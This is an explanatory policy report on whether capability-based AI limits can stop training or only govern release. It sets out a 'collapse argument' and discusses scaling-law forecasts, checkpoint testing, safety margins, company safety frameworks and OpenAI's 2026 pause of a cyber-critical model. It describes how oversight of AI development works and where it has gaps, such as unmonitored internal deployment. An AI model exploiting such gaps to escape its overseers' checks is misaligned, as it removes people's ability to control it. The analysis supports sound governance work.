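# Whether capability-based AI limits can constrain training or only deployment

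## What is a capability-based limit, and why might it govern only deployment?

A capability-based limit is a rule that applies to an AI model because of what the model can do. For example, a legislature might forbid companies to build, or to release, any model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in widely used software. The usual alternative, which governments adopted first, is a limit based on compute, the amount of calculation used to make a model. An American executive order of 2023, which President Trump later revoked, attached duties to models whose training took more than a stated number of arithmetic operations. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 does the same with a lower threshold.

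A compute limit is convenient for lawmakers because a company knows how much compute it will use before training starts. Predicting what the finished model will be able to do is much harder, and people mostly find out by testing it. Critics of capability-based limits argue that if nobody can tell whether a model crosses the limit until it exists, the rule comes too late to stop anyone from making it and can govern only what the company does with it next.

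### One model from plan to release

The objection depends on the order in which a model is trained and used. A general-purpose AI model, the kind behind chatbots and coding agents, consists mostly of weights, a very long list of numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Training produces these numbers. A computer runs the model on an example, measures the error in its prediction and adjusts the weights to reduce it, and repeats this over billions or trillions of examples. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model.

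Suppose a company sets out to build such a model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) divides the work into stages, which overlap in practice.

A developer begins by collecting and cleaning data, settling on a design and reserving chips. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so the developer will have drawn up a budget. No model exists yet, but an official can already know the plan. The EU AI Act's *Recital 112* explains that developers allocate their compute upfront and can therefore tell, before training ends, whether a model will pass the legal threshold. The European Commission's (2025) *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* asks developers to estimate total training compute before the main run starts. If the estimate passes 10^25 operations, they must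 notify the Commission within two weeks, give the figure to two significant digits and explain how they reached it. A developer that thinks its model will be less capable than this figure implies may argue so, and should then describe the capabilities it expects, including forecast test scores. So even at this stage, an official may have the developer's guess about what the model will be able to do.

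The main training run, or pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. During the run, the developer saves copies of the weights, known as checkpoints. A checkpoint is an unfinished model, but the developer can run and test it. Outsiders see much less. A firm that rents out the chips can confirm how much compute its customer is using without seeing the design or the data, as Heim and Koessler (2024) point out in *Training Compute Thresholds*. An auditor could learn a little more under a scheme that annawang (2026) proposes in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Developers would file a hash of each checkpoint, a short fingerprint of its exact weights, before using it. The hash would establish which weights existed on which day, but not what the model can do.

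Pre-training produces a "base model" with broad knowledge but unpolished responses. Post-training makes it useful: the developer trains it further on selected examples, rewarding good outputs and penalising bad ones. Developers usually alternate between training and testing until the results satisfy them, so by the end of post-training they know a good deal about the model, which may be considerably more capable than the base model. In 2024 Heim and Koessler wrote that fine-tuning usually takes about 1% of the compute used in the main training run, and cited estimates that post-training methods could add as much capability as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. Bengio and colleagues report that recent capability gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use.

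Next the company uses the model internally, a stage called internal deployment or internal use. The model writes the company's code, analyses its experiments and helps to build the next model. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) observes that companies often run such models with fewer safeguards than customers get, sometimes in "helpful-only" versions that comply with any request. It also finds that regulators cannot independently establish which internal systems exist, what those systems can do or what they are doing. Outsiders learn only what the company chooses to disclose or the law requires it to disclose.

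Kwon and Casper count a system as internally deployed only if the developer alone has access to it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) rejects that definition because a model sold to the public may also do privileged work inside the company that made it, which raises most of the same concerns. The broader definition is more useful for this report's question, so "internal deployment" here means a developer's use of its own model for real work, whether or not anyone else can use the model. A model that only its developer can use is called "unreleased".

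The last stage is release, or external deployment, when the company lets people outside use the model through a website or a paid interface, or publishes the weights for download. This is the first time that outsiders, including customers, academics, journalists and competitors, can test the model without special access from the company. By then, it may be late to act on the results if the company has published the weights. Recital 112 warns that measures to ensure compliance may be harder to carry out after an open-source release.

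### Counting before, testing after

An outsider, then, can learn the compute early and the capability late. A worked example shows how wide the gap is.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The common unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation. FLOP measures an amount and not a speed: *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, compares it to the distance a car has travelled. A chip's speed is its operations per second. Say the company has 100,000 chips, each able to do 10^15 operations a second, and that in practice it gets 40% of that speed out of them. Then:

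100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^19 operations per second

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^19) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

The largest training runs have probably passed 10^26 FLOP already, so the example is realistic. The company would know every number in it before training starts. If a law set a compute cap at 10^26, an amount that nobody may exceed, the company would know on the day it booked the chips that a five-week run was illegal. If the law set only a compute threshold, an amount above which duties begin, the company would know in advance when those duties would begin. The same cluster would pass the EU's figure of 10^25 just before the end of the third day.

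A capability-based limit, unlike the cap, might say that no one may train a model that can break into a well-defended corporate network without human help. The number of chips, their speed and the length of the booking are not enough to tell whether a planned model will have that ability. To find out, someone has to run a capability evaluation, giving the model that task or similar ones and seeing how it does, which is possible only once there is a model to test. Heim and Koessler list capability evaluations as "not measurable before development", and this is one of their reasons for preferring compute as the measure that first brings a model to a regulator's attention.

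An evaluation is also less conclusive than a count of operations. A count gives a single number, within some margin. An evaluation can show that a model has an ability, but it is poor at showing that a model lacks one, because slightly rewording a task can change the result a lot.

One reason to move away from compute limits is that the same ability needs less compute each year. Bengio and colleagues estimate that training efficiency improves roughly two- to sixfold a year. At that pace, an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP now would take between about 3 × 10^24 and 2.5 × 10^25 in two years. Another reason is that compute is a rough proxy for danger. It correlates with a model's prediction error, which correlates with capability, which correlates with risk, but each of these links is loose. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* gives the example of OpenAI's o1, a reasoning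 model that took only a little more compute than its predecessor GPT-4o but scored 77% on a test of graduate-level science, compared with GPT-4o's 48%. A cap on compute would hardly have distinguished between the two models.

### The collapse argument

The objection to capability-based limits deserves a name, and "the collapse argument" fits, because its conclusion is that a limit on what companies may build collapses into a limit on what they may deploy. In steps, it runs:

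Premise 1: A limit can bind only acts that come after someone has observed its trigger.

Premise 2: The trigger of a capability-based limit is what a model can do, and people observe this only after training.

Preliminary conclusion: A capability-based limit can bind only acts that come after training.

Premise 3: Of the acts that come after training, release is the only one that the law usually reaches.

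Main conclusion: In practice, a capability-based limit governs only release.

The preliminary conclusion is stronger than the main one. If Premises 1 and 2 hold, no drafting can make a capability-based limit stop a training run, because the obstacle is what anyone can know and when they can know it. The narrowing from "after training" to "release" depends on current law, which a legislature could change. Someone might therefore accept the preliminary conclusion and still think the main one avoidable.

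Premise 1 has practical appeal. An official who wants to halt a training run because the model is too capable needs evidence that it is, and on the first day of the run nobody has tested the model.

The literature contains a weaker version of Premise 2. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) grants that tying scrutiny to capabilities would be more direct, but says that governments use compute as a stand-in because we often learn of capabilities "only after the system is trained, or even deployed". Heim and Koessler write that evaluations are possible "during and after development". Neither source says that capabilities can never be seen until training has finished, as the strict form of the premise requires.

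Kwon and Casper provide the best support for Premise 3. They examined the EU's AI Act with its code of practice, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a proposed federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. They trace the pattern to ordinary product law, which assumes that a firm develops a product before selling it and attaches duties at the point of sale. The federal bill fits the premise exactly, since it provides for enforcement only once a company has released a system. The state laws fit less well because both explicitly address internal use, although they leave key words such as "extensively" undefined and provide no independent way to verify what a company reports. The word "usually" in the premise is therefore about right, though the exceptions are growing.

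### Replies, and who makes them

Each of the replies to the collapse argument denies a particular premise, and they can succeed or fail separately.

Forecasting is one reply to Premise 2. If a developer can use smaller models or the planned compute to predict what the large model will be able to do, then people can know the capability well enough to act on it before the run begins, even if nobody has observed it. Testing during the run is another reply. In a 29-day run, evaluating a checkpoint on day 15 would come early enough for the limit to apply to the remaining 14 days and all of post-training.

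A compute presumption contradicts Premise 1, that nothing can bind until someone has observed the trigger, but not Premise 2. The EU's law has a category for models with "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have them unless its developer shows otherwise, so duties can begin before anyone knows whether it does. *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, defends this kind of filter, arguing that regulators need some way to decide which models to evaluate.

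Later penalties are also a reply to Premise 1. A company that expects a heavy fine if its model turns out to be over the limit has a reason to be careful during training, before anyone has seen the result. The annawang proposal includes a small version of this, a penalty for a developer that declares a model exempt and later discovers that it was not.

Rules on internal use and on weights are compatible with the late discovery of capability, but not with Premise 3. In *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, a brief for the Brennan Center for Justice, Toh (2026) wants safeguards to cover risky internal uses of advanced models as well as public releases. A waiting period is one such rule. Under annawang's version, a developer could not use any checkpoint of a covered model for internal work other than safety testing until a fixed number of days after its fingerprint was filed.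 The wait would be ten days at first and perhaps ninety eventually. For weights, the AI Act provides that developers of the most capable class of models should protect them against cyberattack throughout their life cycle where appropriate. The European Commission dates that cycle from the start of the main training run, so the duty can apply to unreleased weights.

Although the argument places internal use "after training", rules on it can also affect the training of later models, because companies use finished models to build new ones. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) proposes that, for AI research, companies use only models that finished training some months earlier, perhaps nine.

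People in this debate fall roughly into three camps. Those who would limit inputs tend to share the collapse argument's doubts about timing and conclude that the limit should be on compute. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes making a compute threshold the main trigger for a pause in AI development, to intervene before uncontrollable capabilities appear, and using evaluations only to adjust the threshold. Those who would gate both training and deployment by capability have to reject at least one of the collapse argument's premises. Lifland and colleagues are in this camp, since they want to moderate when companies develop AIs above a specified level. Those who would regulate only release or use can accept the whole argument and keep their position. Lorica leans this way in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* (2026). By default, he prefers to govern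 AI applications through each industry's existing laws, though he thinks a requirement to evaluate internal models before they help develop their successors is more practical, at least in principle, than a ban on self-improving AI.

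## Can a model's capabilities be predicted before it is trained?

If forecasts of a planned model's capabilities were reliable, Premise 2 of the collapse argument would fail, and an official could refuse the plan before training began.

Developers already forecast how a model will perform before they train it, because a leading training run costs too much to start without some idea of the result. They can predict a model's average error on text very accurately. They are much worse at predicting whether it will be able to do a specific task, which is what capability-based limits are usually about.

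### Predicting loss

A language model's loss is its average error in predicting the next piece of a text. Loss falls along a smooth curve as training compute rises, and researchers call this curve a scaling law. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives it in this form:

L(C) = aC^b + c

A model's final loss can be modeled as L = aC^b + c, where L is the loss and C is training compute. The developer trains several small models and finds the values of a, b and c that fit them best. The exponent b is negative, so the first term shrinks as compute grows. The constant c is the loss that would remain even with unlimited compute, because no amount of training makes text fully predictable. If b were −0.05, each tenfold increase in compute would shrink the first term by 11%. This regularity lets the developer extend the curve from small runs to a much larger one.

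OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss on internal code that was not in the training data with high accuracy. It fitted a curve to the results of small models trained by the same methods, using no more than a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It made the prediction shortly after the main run started, without using any partial results from that run.

A developer could probably give an official a planned model's loss before training it, but nobody can tell from that figure whether the model could write a working cyberattack.

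### From loss to performance on tasks

OpenAI also predicted GPT-4's scores on HumanEval, a test of writing short Python programs. It set aside the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty, and extrapolated from models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It registered the predictions before training finished. They were accurate for most groups, though GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest one.

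This is impressive, but OpenAI could use the method only on problems that every small model solved at least once, given many attempts. That matters a great deal for a legal limit, because officials will worry most about abilities that small models lack altogether, and for those there are no small-model successes to extrapolate from.

A trend can also reverse. In the Hindsight Neglect task, a model has to say whether a bet was worth taking, given the odds. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the worked examples in the prompt include only good bets that won and bad bets that lost. The test question then describes a bet whose result does not match its odds, so a model that has learned to judge by results gets it wrong. Larger models had been doing worse on this task, so anyone extending the trend would have expected GPT-4 to do worse still, but it did better.

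*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) traces part of the difficulty to how multiple-choice tests are scored. A model gives some probability to every possible continuation of a text, but the evaluator compares only the listed answers and marks the question correct if the right one has the highest probability. Suppose a larger model raises the probability of the right answer from 2% to 6%, but raises that of one wrong answer from 1% to 7%. The larger model now gets the question wrong, even though it gives the right answer a higher probability than before.

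They measured the effect with five families of models and twelve benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models. On one set of science questions, the raw log-probability of the right answer correlated with compute at above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. After the rescaling, only 40% of the questions had a correlation that high, and switching to plain right-or-wrong marking lowered the correlations further. To predict the score, a forecaster would also need to know how the probabilities of the wrong answers change with compute, which ordinary scaling laws leave out.

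The second step, predicting task performance from loss, often fails. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from a 2024 study by Gadre and colleagues. Performance improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell on 18 of them (39%). On the other 28 it got worse, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, fluctuated or showed no trend. Small changes in the set-up also mattered. Performance on a test of common-sense questions followed a smooth curve in one research group's experiments but went up and down in another's, which differed in the details of the models and the test.

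The 39% figure is not the chance that a leading developer's forecast will succeed, because most of the tasks were established academic tests and a developer can hold its data and set-up fixed, while these vary in a comparison across studies. Lourie and colleagues also say that better techniques may remove some of the difficulty. Their result still means that a forecaster has to show that a given task scales predictably before relying on the curve.

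Results from 2026 are more favorable to forecasting when researchers control the conditions. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) highlights a finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that loss tracks capability across changes in model size and design, as long as the pre-training data stays the same. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026), training runs that differed in size and in how they stretched limited data all fell on one curve relating loss to task performance. But the small models scored close to zero on the harder tests, including HumanEval, so for those the researchers measured the probability a model gave to the correct solution. That probability changes smoothly, but it still has to be converted into a success rate, a step that Schaeffer and colleagues found difficult.

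### An average score and a dangerous ability

Average scores are easier to predict than scores on single tasks because errors partly cancel. If forecasts for 100 tasks each had an independent error of 20 percentage points, the forecast for their average would typically be off by only 2. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) cites a study by Owen in which compute predicted the overall score on a large collection of language tasks but not the scores on individual tasks.

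The Epoch Capabilities Index is a more elaborate overall score, which Epoch AI calculates by combining results from many benchmarks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. Epoch AI compares the index to an IQ test because it is meant to capture broad ability rather than specific skills. A regulator could therefore forecast a model's index score accurately and still not know whether the model could break into a company's network.

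Predictions of real-world performance based on index scores can be badly wrong. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) examines estimates, derived from index scores, of how long a task models can complete with 80% success. These estimates were 33 times the figure OpenAI reports from its internal work and 41 times Google's. Some of that gap must come from comparing tidy test problems with messy research, but a law about dangerous abilities would face the same mismatch.

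Dangerous tasks often have many steps, which makes a model's performance on them even harder to forecast. A model that gets each of 20 steps right 90% of the time will complete the task in 12% of its attempts, while one that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete it in 82%. Steady progress on the steps therefore looks like a sudden jump in the test that a law would use. A forecaster who can measure each step separately may be able to predict the jump, but only if they know the steps in advance.

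Another approach is to look inside the model for early signs. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) examined checkpoints from five small public models that suddenly learn to copy repeated sequences. At one checkpoint the models could barely copy, yet an internal component known to support copying had already reached about ten times its starting level. By the next checkpoint the models could copy. However, this warning comes only after training has begun, and the researchers knew which component to watch because earlier work had explained how models copy. Nobody has a comparable account of how a model learns to run a cyberattack.

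### An industry trend and one planned run

Many published forecasts are about the best model that anyone will have by a given date. Pimpale and colleagues tested six methods for making such forecasts on 38 models, fitting each method to older models and checking it against newer ones. The best method used release date to estimate a measure of general ability, then used that estimate to predict a benchmark score, with a typical error of about 8 percentage points. Predicting the score directly from compute gave an error of about 12 points. Release date probably works better because it reflects improved methods as well as larger budgets.

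METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tracks a different trend, the "time horizon", which is how long skilled people take on tasks that a model completes half the time. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the horizon of the leading models doubled every four months on METR's original plot. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, added tasks that take people far longer and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked an analysis of METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the times people take. This changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but a systematic error in those times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either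 direction, which is almost five months of progress at one doubling every four months. A law that set its limit at a particular horizon would be subject to this uncertainty even if the trend were steady.

The trend also covers some kinds of work better than others. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful.

Trends can change with little warning. Epoch AI's index rose by about 6 points a year for models without reasoning training, which teaches a model to work through a problem at length before answering. Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the index has risen by 14 points a year. Extending the earlier trend to June 2026 gives a top score of about 144, but Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 162 that month.

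Even with a perfect trend, an official could predict little about one company's planned model. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro on 23 April 2026, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V4-Pro the next day. They scored 161.7 and 149.2 on Epoch AI's index, a gap equal to more than ten months of progress at the frontier. Knowing the compute helps, but models with similar pre-training compute can differ widely after post-training. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) therefore estimates a score near the top of the range that models with a given amount of compute achieve. This estimate suits a legal limit better than an average does, because the official wants to know how capable the planned model might be.

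For a particular run, the developer's own experiments are the best evidence. GPT-4 is the classic case for pre-training. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, attempted something similar for reinforcement learning, the part of post-training in which a model tries problems and receives rewards for good answers. They used an S-shaped curve:

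R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (C_mid ÷ C)^B)

R₀ is the share of problems the model solves at the start, and A is the ceiling it approaches with more compute. C_mid is the amount of compute at which the model has made half the gain from R₀ to A, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. Researchers fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a training run on mathematics problems (a GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour) and extended it to 100,000. The model's actual results stayed close to the extended curve. Across three repeated runs, the estimated ceiling varied by about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1.

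This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can be predictable, but it falls well short of a forecast made before training. The prediction covered only a doubling of compute, so half of the run had to happen first. The main test used held-out problems from the same collection as the training problems, so it measured improvement at a known skill, not whether new skills appeared. The ceiling also depended on technical choices. In one comparison, using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised it from 0.52 to 0.61. A forecast may therefore fail if the developer files it and then changes the training method.

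### What a safety margin would cost

A forecast does not have to be exact to support a limit on training. The developer can aim below the limit and leave room for error. Suppose a law sets a limit L on some capability index, and a developer plans a model with a forecast score of T. The actual score will be T plus an error. If the errors follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of s, the chance of exceeding the limit is 5% when the gap between L and T is 1.645 standard deviations:

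T = L − 1.645s

With an invented limit of 160 and s = 3, the developer must aim at 160 − 4.9, or about 155. If the index rises by 15 points a year, 4.9 points are about four months of progress. The developer gives up roughly that much capability to be reasonably sure of staying legal. The margin grows with the error and with the caution that the law demands:

| Standard deviation of error | Accepted chance of breach | Target score | Progress given up |
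| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 points | 5% | 155 | 4 months |
| 3 points | 1% | 153 | 6 months |
| 6 points | 5% | 150 | 8 months |
| 6 points | 1% | 146 | 11 months |

An s of 3 is plausible for a general index. Using data from September 2026, Epoch AI gave a 90% prediction interval of 165.2 to 175.0 for a record-setting model released on 3 December. A normal distribution with an interval that wide has a standard deviation of almost exactly 3. But Epoch AI's interval is lopsided, reaching 6.2 points above the central estimate and only 3.6 below it. Since a forecasting error breaks a limit only when the model scores higher than predicted, a developer would be wiser to leave a margin of 6 points, or about five months of progress. The interval is also for the industry's next record, so the error for one planned run could be larger or smaller.

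The margin is likely to be wider for particular abilities. Pimpale and colleagues' best guess was that well-equipped AI agents would reach 90% on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, in December 2026, with a 95% interval from April 2026 to April 2029. Their best guess for when agents would match experts on RE-Bench, a test of AI research tasks, was also December 2026, with an interval from August 2025 to May 2033. A limit needs a margin only for abilities that arrive earlier than predicted, so these figures imply a margin of about eight months for the cybersecurity test and sixteen for the research one.

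The formula gives the risk for only one run. If five developers each accept a 5% chance of breach, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one exceeds the limit is 23%. The formula also assumes that future errors will resemble past ones, and a change like the arrival of reasoning models breaks that assumption.

### Who would make the forecast

The developer is the obvious party to predict a model's capabilities, because it has the small runs, the training method and the test results. Anthropic tracks its models on its own version of a capability index, using internal as well as public benchmarks, according to a summary, *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. Outsiders can make some predictions with less information. *Retrospective on 'GPT-4 Predictions' After the Release of GPT-4*, a forum post, reports that the writer's earlier predictions of GPT-4's loss and some of its abilities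 were fairly accurate. They were based on public scaling laws and assumed no major advance in methods. On the prediction market Manifold, *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* let traders bet on the year's top score, and at one point they put the chance of 170 to 175 at 29%. But outsiders often lack the inputs for predicting a particular run; OpenAI's report on GPT-4, for example, disclosed neither the model's size nor its training compute.

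A developer that needs permission to train has a reason to forecast low capabilities. The same model can get very different scores depending on how hard the testers try. Pimpale and colleagues got about 33% from Claude 3.5 Sonnet on a software engineering test with a simple set of tools, while the best public set-up got 62%. A developer could therefore base a low forecast on the simple set-up and still describe its method honestly. The European Commission's guidelines already create a mild version of this incentive, since a developer may cite forecast scores to argue that its model is less capable than its compute implies.

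A small bias in forecasts can greatly increase the chance of exceeding a capability limit. In the example above, if the developer's forecasts run 3 points too low on average and it still aims for a forecast score of 155, its chance of exceeding 160 rises from 5% to about 26%.

A regulator could discourage deliberately low forecasts by specifying the tests and the effort that goes into them, and by requiring developers to register predictions before training. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that it hoped such registration would become common. The regulator could also demand the forecast that the company used internally to justify the cost of the run, since managers had reason to want that forecast to be accurate. Penalties for wrong forecasts would also help. The regulator could eventually detect a habit of forecasting low from past errors, but large runs are rare. With s = 3, it would need about four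 completed runs for a 3-point bias to be two standard errors from zero.

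## Can a training run be tested and stopped partway?

To forecast a model's capability before training, a developer has to extrapolate from small models to one that may use a thousand times more compute. Testing during training requires less extrapolation, because the developer measures the partly trained model and predicts only the next part of the run. If such tests work, Premise 2 of the collapse argument is false in its strict form, because people can observe a model's capability while they can still stop its training.

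### From checkpoint to decision

Suppose a law forbids training a model beyond a certain level of skill at breaking into computer networks. To comply, the developer saves a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, during the run and gives it to its testers. Training can continue while they test it.

A checkpoint from pre-training is hard to test because a base model tends to continue a text instead of doing the task it describes. Testers therefore give it some quick post-training. OpenAI's first framework for dangerous capabilities, from 2023, also required them to fine-tune the model for the dangerous skill itself, according to *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which the company was still applying in September 2026, calls for testing a variant that almost never refuses, with the most capable settings and the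 best available scaffolds (software that gives a model tools and lets it work in many steps). The aim is to find out what a determined attacker could get from the model.

OpenAI then runs automated tests, for which it chooses a warning score in advance, and slower "deep dives", in which experts probe the model or carry out laboratory studies. An internal Safety Advisory Group compares the results with the threshold and makes a recommendation to the company's leaders. If they decide to halt, engineers stop updating the weights and keep the latest checkpoint so that they can resume from it. The checkpoint that failed the test is still on the company's disks after a halt.

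Someone also has to decide when training may resume. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026) distinguishes "red-lighting", which halts progress, from "green-lighting", which approves further steps once they are safe enough. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, expects green-lighting to be harder to organise between countries, because evaluators might have to see algorithms that each country wants to keep secret.

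### How far a model can overshoot

Testing takes time, so developers test at intervals. Some have tied the interval to "effective compute", which is training compute adjusted for better methods. If a new method makes training twice as efficient, each operation counts double. OpenAI's 2023 framework required tests at least every time effective compute doubled. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, required them at every fourfold increase and also every three months.

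Let k be the factor by which compute grows between tests. In the worst case, a model passes the limit just after a test at compute C. The next test comes at kC, when the model has had almost k times the compute it needed to reach the limit. If training continues at r operations a day for the d days that testing takes, the developer gets the results at kC + rd. As a multiple of C, the overshoot is then:

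k + rd ÷ C

The 29-day run described earlier does about 3.5 × 10^24 operations a day and ends at 10^26. Suppose the developer tests the model on day 7, at 2.5 × 10^25, and the model exceeds the limit shortly afterwards. Each round of tests takes five days.

| Growth in compute between tests (k) | Day of next test | Overshoot at that test | Overshoot when results arrive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
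| 1.25 | 9 | 1.25 | 1.9 |
| 1.5 | 11 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 14 | 2 | 2.7 |
| 4 | 29 | 4 | 4 (the main run is over) |

Testing more often has a limited effect on the overshoot, because the five-day wait adds about 0.7 to it whatever the interval. Faster tests would help a good deal. With k at 1.25, cutting the wait from five days to one would reduce the overshoot from 1.9 to 1.4. A fourfold interval may be reasonable for comparing one generation of models with the next, but it is nearly useless within a single run, because three quarters of the run falls between the last two tests.

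The developer could avoid the extra 0.7 by pausing the run until the results arrive. At an assumed price of $2 per chip per hour, leaving 100,000 chips idle for five days would cost $24 million, or about 17% of the price of the whole 29-day run. The cost would be lower if the chips could do other work during the pause.

Whether a twofold or threefold overshoot in compute matters depends on how abruptly the danger rises. Bengio and colleagues estimate that training efficiency improves two- to sixfold a year, so doubling compute is equivalent to about five months to a year of better methods. An overshoot of that size is tolerable if the legislature has set its limit well below the dangerous level.

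Anthropic's 2023 policy included a safety margin. The company intended its tests to give warning while a model would still need six times as much effective compute to reach the dangerous level. A model that narrowly passed one test would face the next after a fourfold increase in effective compute, which left a further factor of 1.5 for training that continued during the tests. In theory, this would keep a model from reaching the dangerous level.

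After a year, however, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged in its public log of policy changes that it could not confidently predict the buffer with its techniques, and that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish a buffer. It had also finished one round of tests three days late and left basic techniques, such as prompting the model to reason step by step, out of others. Anthropic judged that none of this had created more than minimal risk, which may well be right for the models of 2024. But the buffer also depends on a forecast, in this case of what a model will do with six times the compute. That is easier than forecasting from a model a thousand times smaller, yet Anthropic, the company most committed to the method, could not do it with confidence.

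### What the companies promised

In May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Each agreed to define the risks it would consider intolerable and, in the extreme case, not to "develop or deploy" a model at all if it could not keep the risks below its thresholds. The word "develop" extends the promise to the period before release. But the commitments are voluntary, and each company sets its own thresholds. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies that have published such policies, and those of the leading three differ considerably in what they would stop.

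Anthropic's policy was the strictest. It defined a series of AI Safety Levels, each with its own safeguards. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company promised to pause both development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original text, which required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if scaling outpaced its safety procedures.

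Anthropic dropped the promise in version 3.0 of the policy, in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, it did so partly because it saw little sense in binding itself while competitors raced ahead. The new version relies on published safety goals and on reports that quantify the risk from the company's deployed models. Anthropic clarified in April that it can still pause whenever it sees fit, but its revision log through version 3.3, in May, lists no change that restores the obligation.

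This is evidence against relying on voluntary promises, but weaker evidence against a law. A law that applied to every developer in a country would remove much of the worry about domestic competitors, though not about foreign ones. A legal limit would, however, share a problem Anthropic was having with its tests. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic reported that ruling out that a model had reached its threshold for AI research ability was becoming harder and required more subjective judgements than it would like.

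OpenAI has two thresholds, "High" and "Critical", in each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In cybersecurity, a High model can automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate finding and exploiting useful flaws. A Critical model can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or can devise and carry out new kinds of attack given only a broad goal. OpenAI must secure a High model during development, but the main safeguards are due only before release and, in cybersecurity, also before large-scale internal use. If a model is Critical, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards.

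OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement can be met in two ways, and the second involves a delay. The first is a superhuman AI researcher. The second is a generation of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, perhaps four weeks, sustained for several months. If "several" means three, OpenAI could train three new generations before the second indicator showed that the threshold had been reached.

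Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also uses the word "critical", but with a much milder effect. A model that reaches a Critical Capability Level needs deployment safeguards before release and, if the capability concerns AI research, before high-risk internal use. The framework exempts "further development" from these safeguards. Further training still requires adequate security for the weights, but the company can meet that requirement by judging that its existing security matches what others apply to similar models.

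| Policy | Threshold | Effect on training | Effect on release |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, 2023 to February 2026 | Next AI Safety Level | Pause until safeguards are ready | Pause until safeguards are ready |
| Anthropic, since February 2026 | Several capability thresholds | No required pause | Published risk reports on deployed models |
| OpenAI | High | Continues with security controls | Waits for safeguards |
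| OpenAI | Critical | Halts until the company specifies safeguards | Waits for safeguards |
| Google DeepMind | Critical Capability Level | Continues if the weights are secure enough | Waits for safeguards |

### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

The best-documented case of test results interrupting training is OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August 2026, after a few days of evaluations, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had Critical ability in cybersecurity. OpenAI paused all internal work on the model that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. On 18 August, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reported that many Astra workloads were still paused and that the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was on hold. OpenAI restarted a large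 run on 28 August. On 1 September, *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) confirmed that the model was Critical, and OpenAI released it on 3 September.

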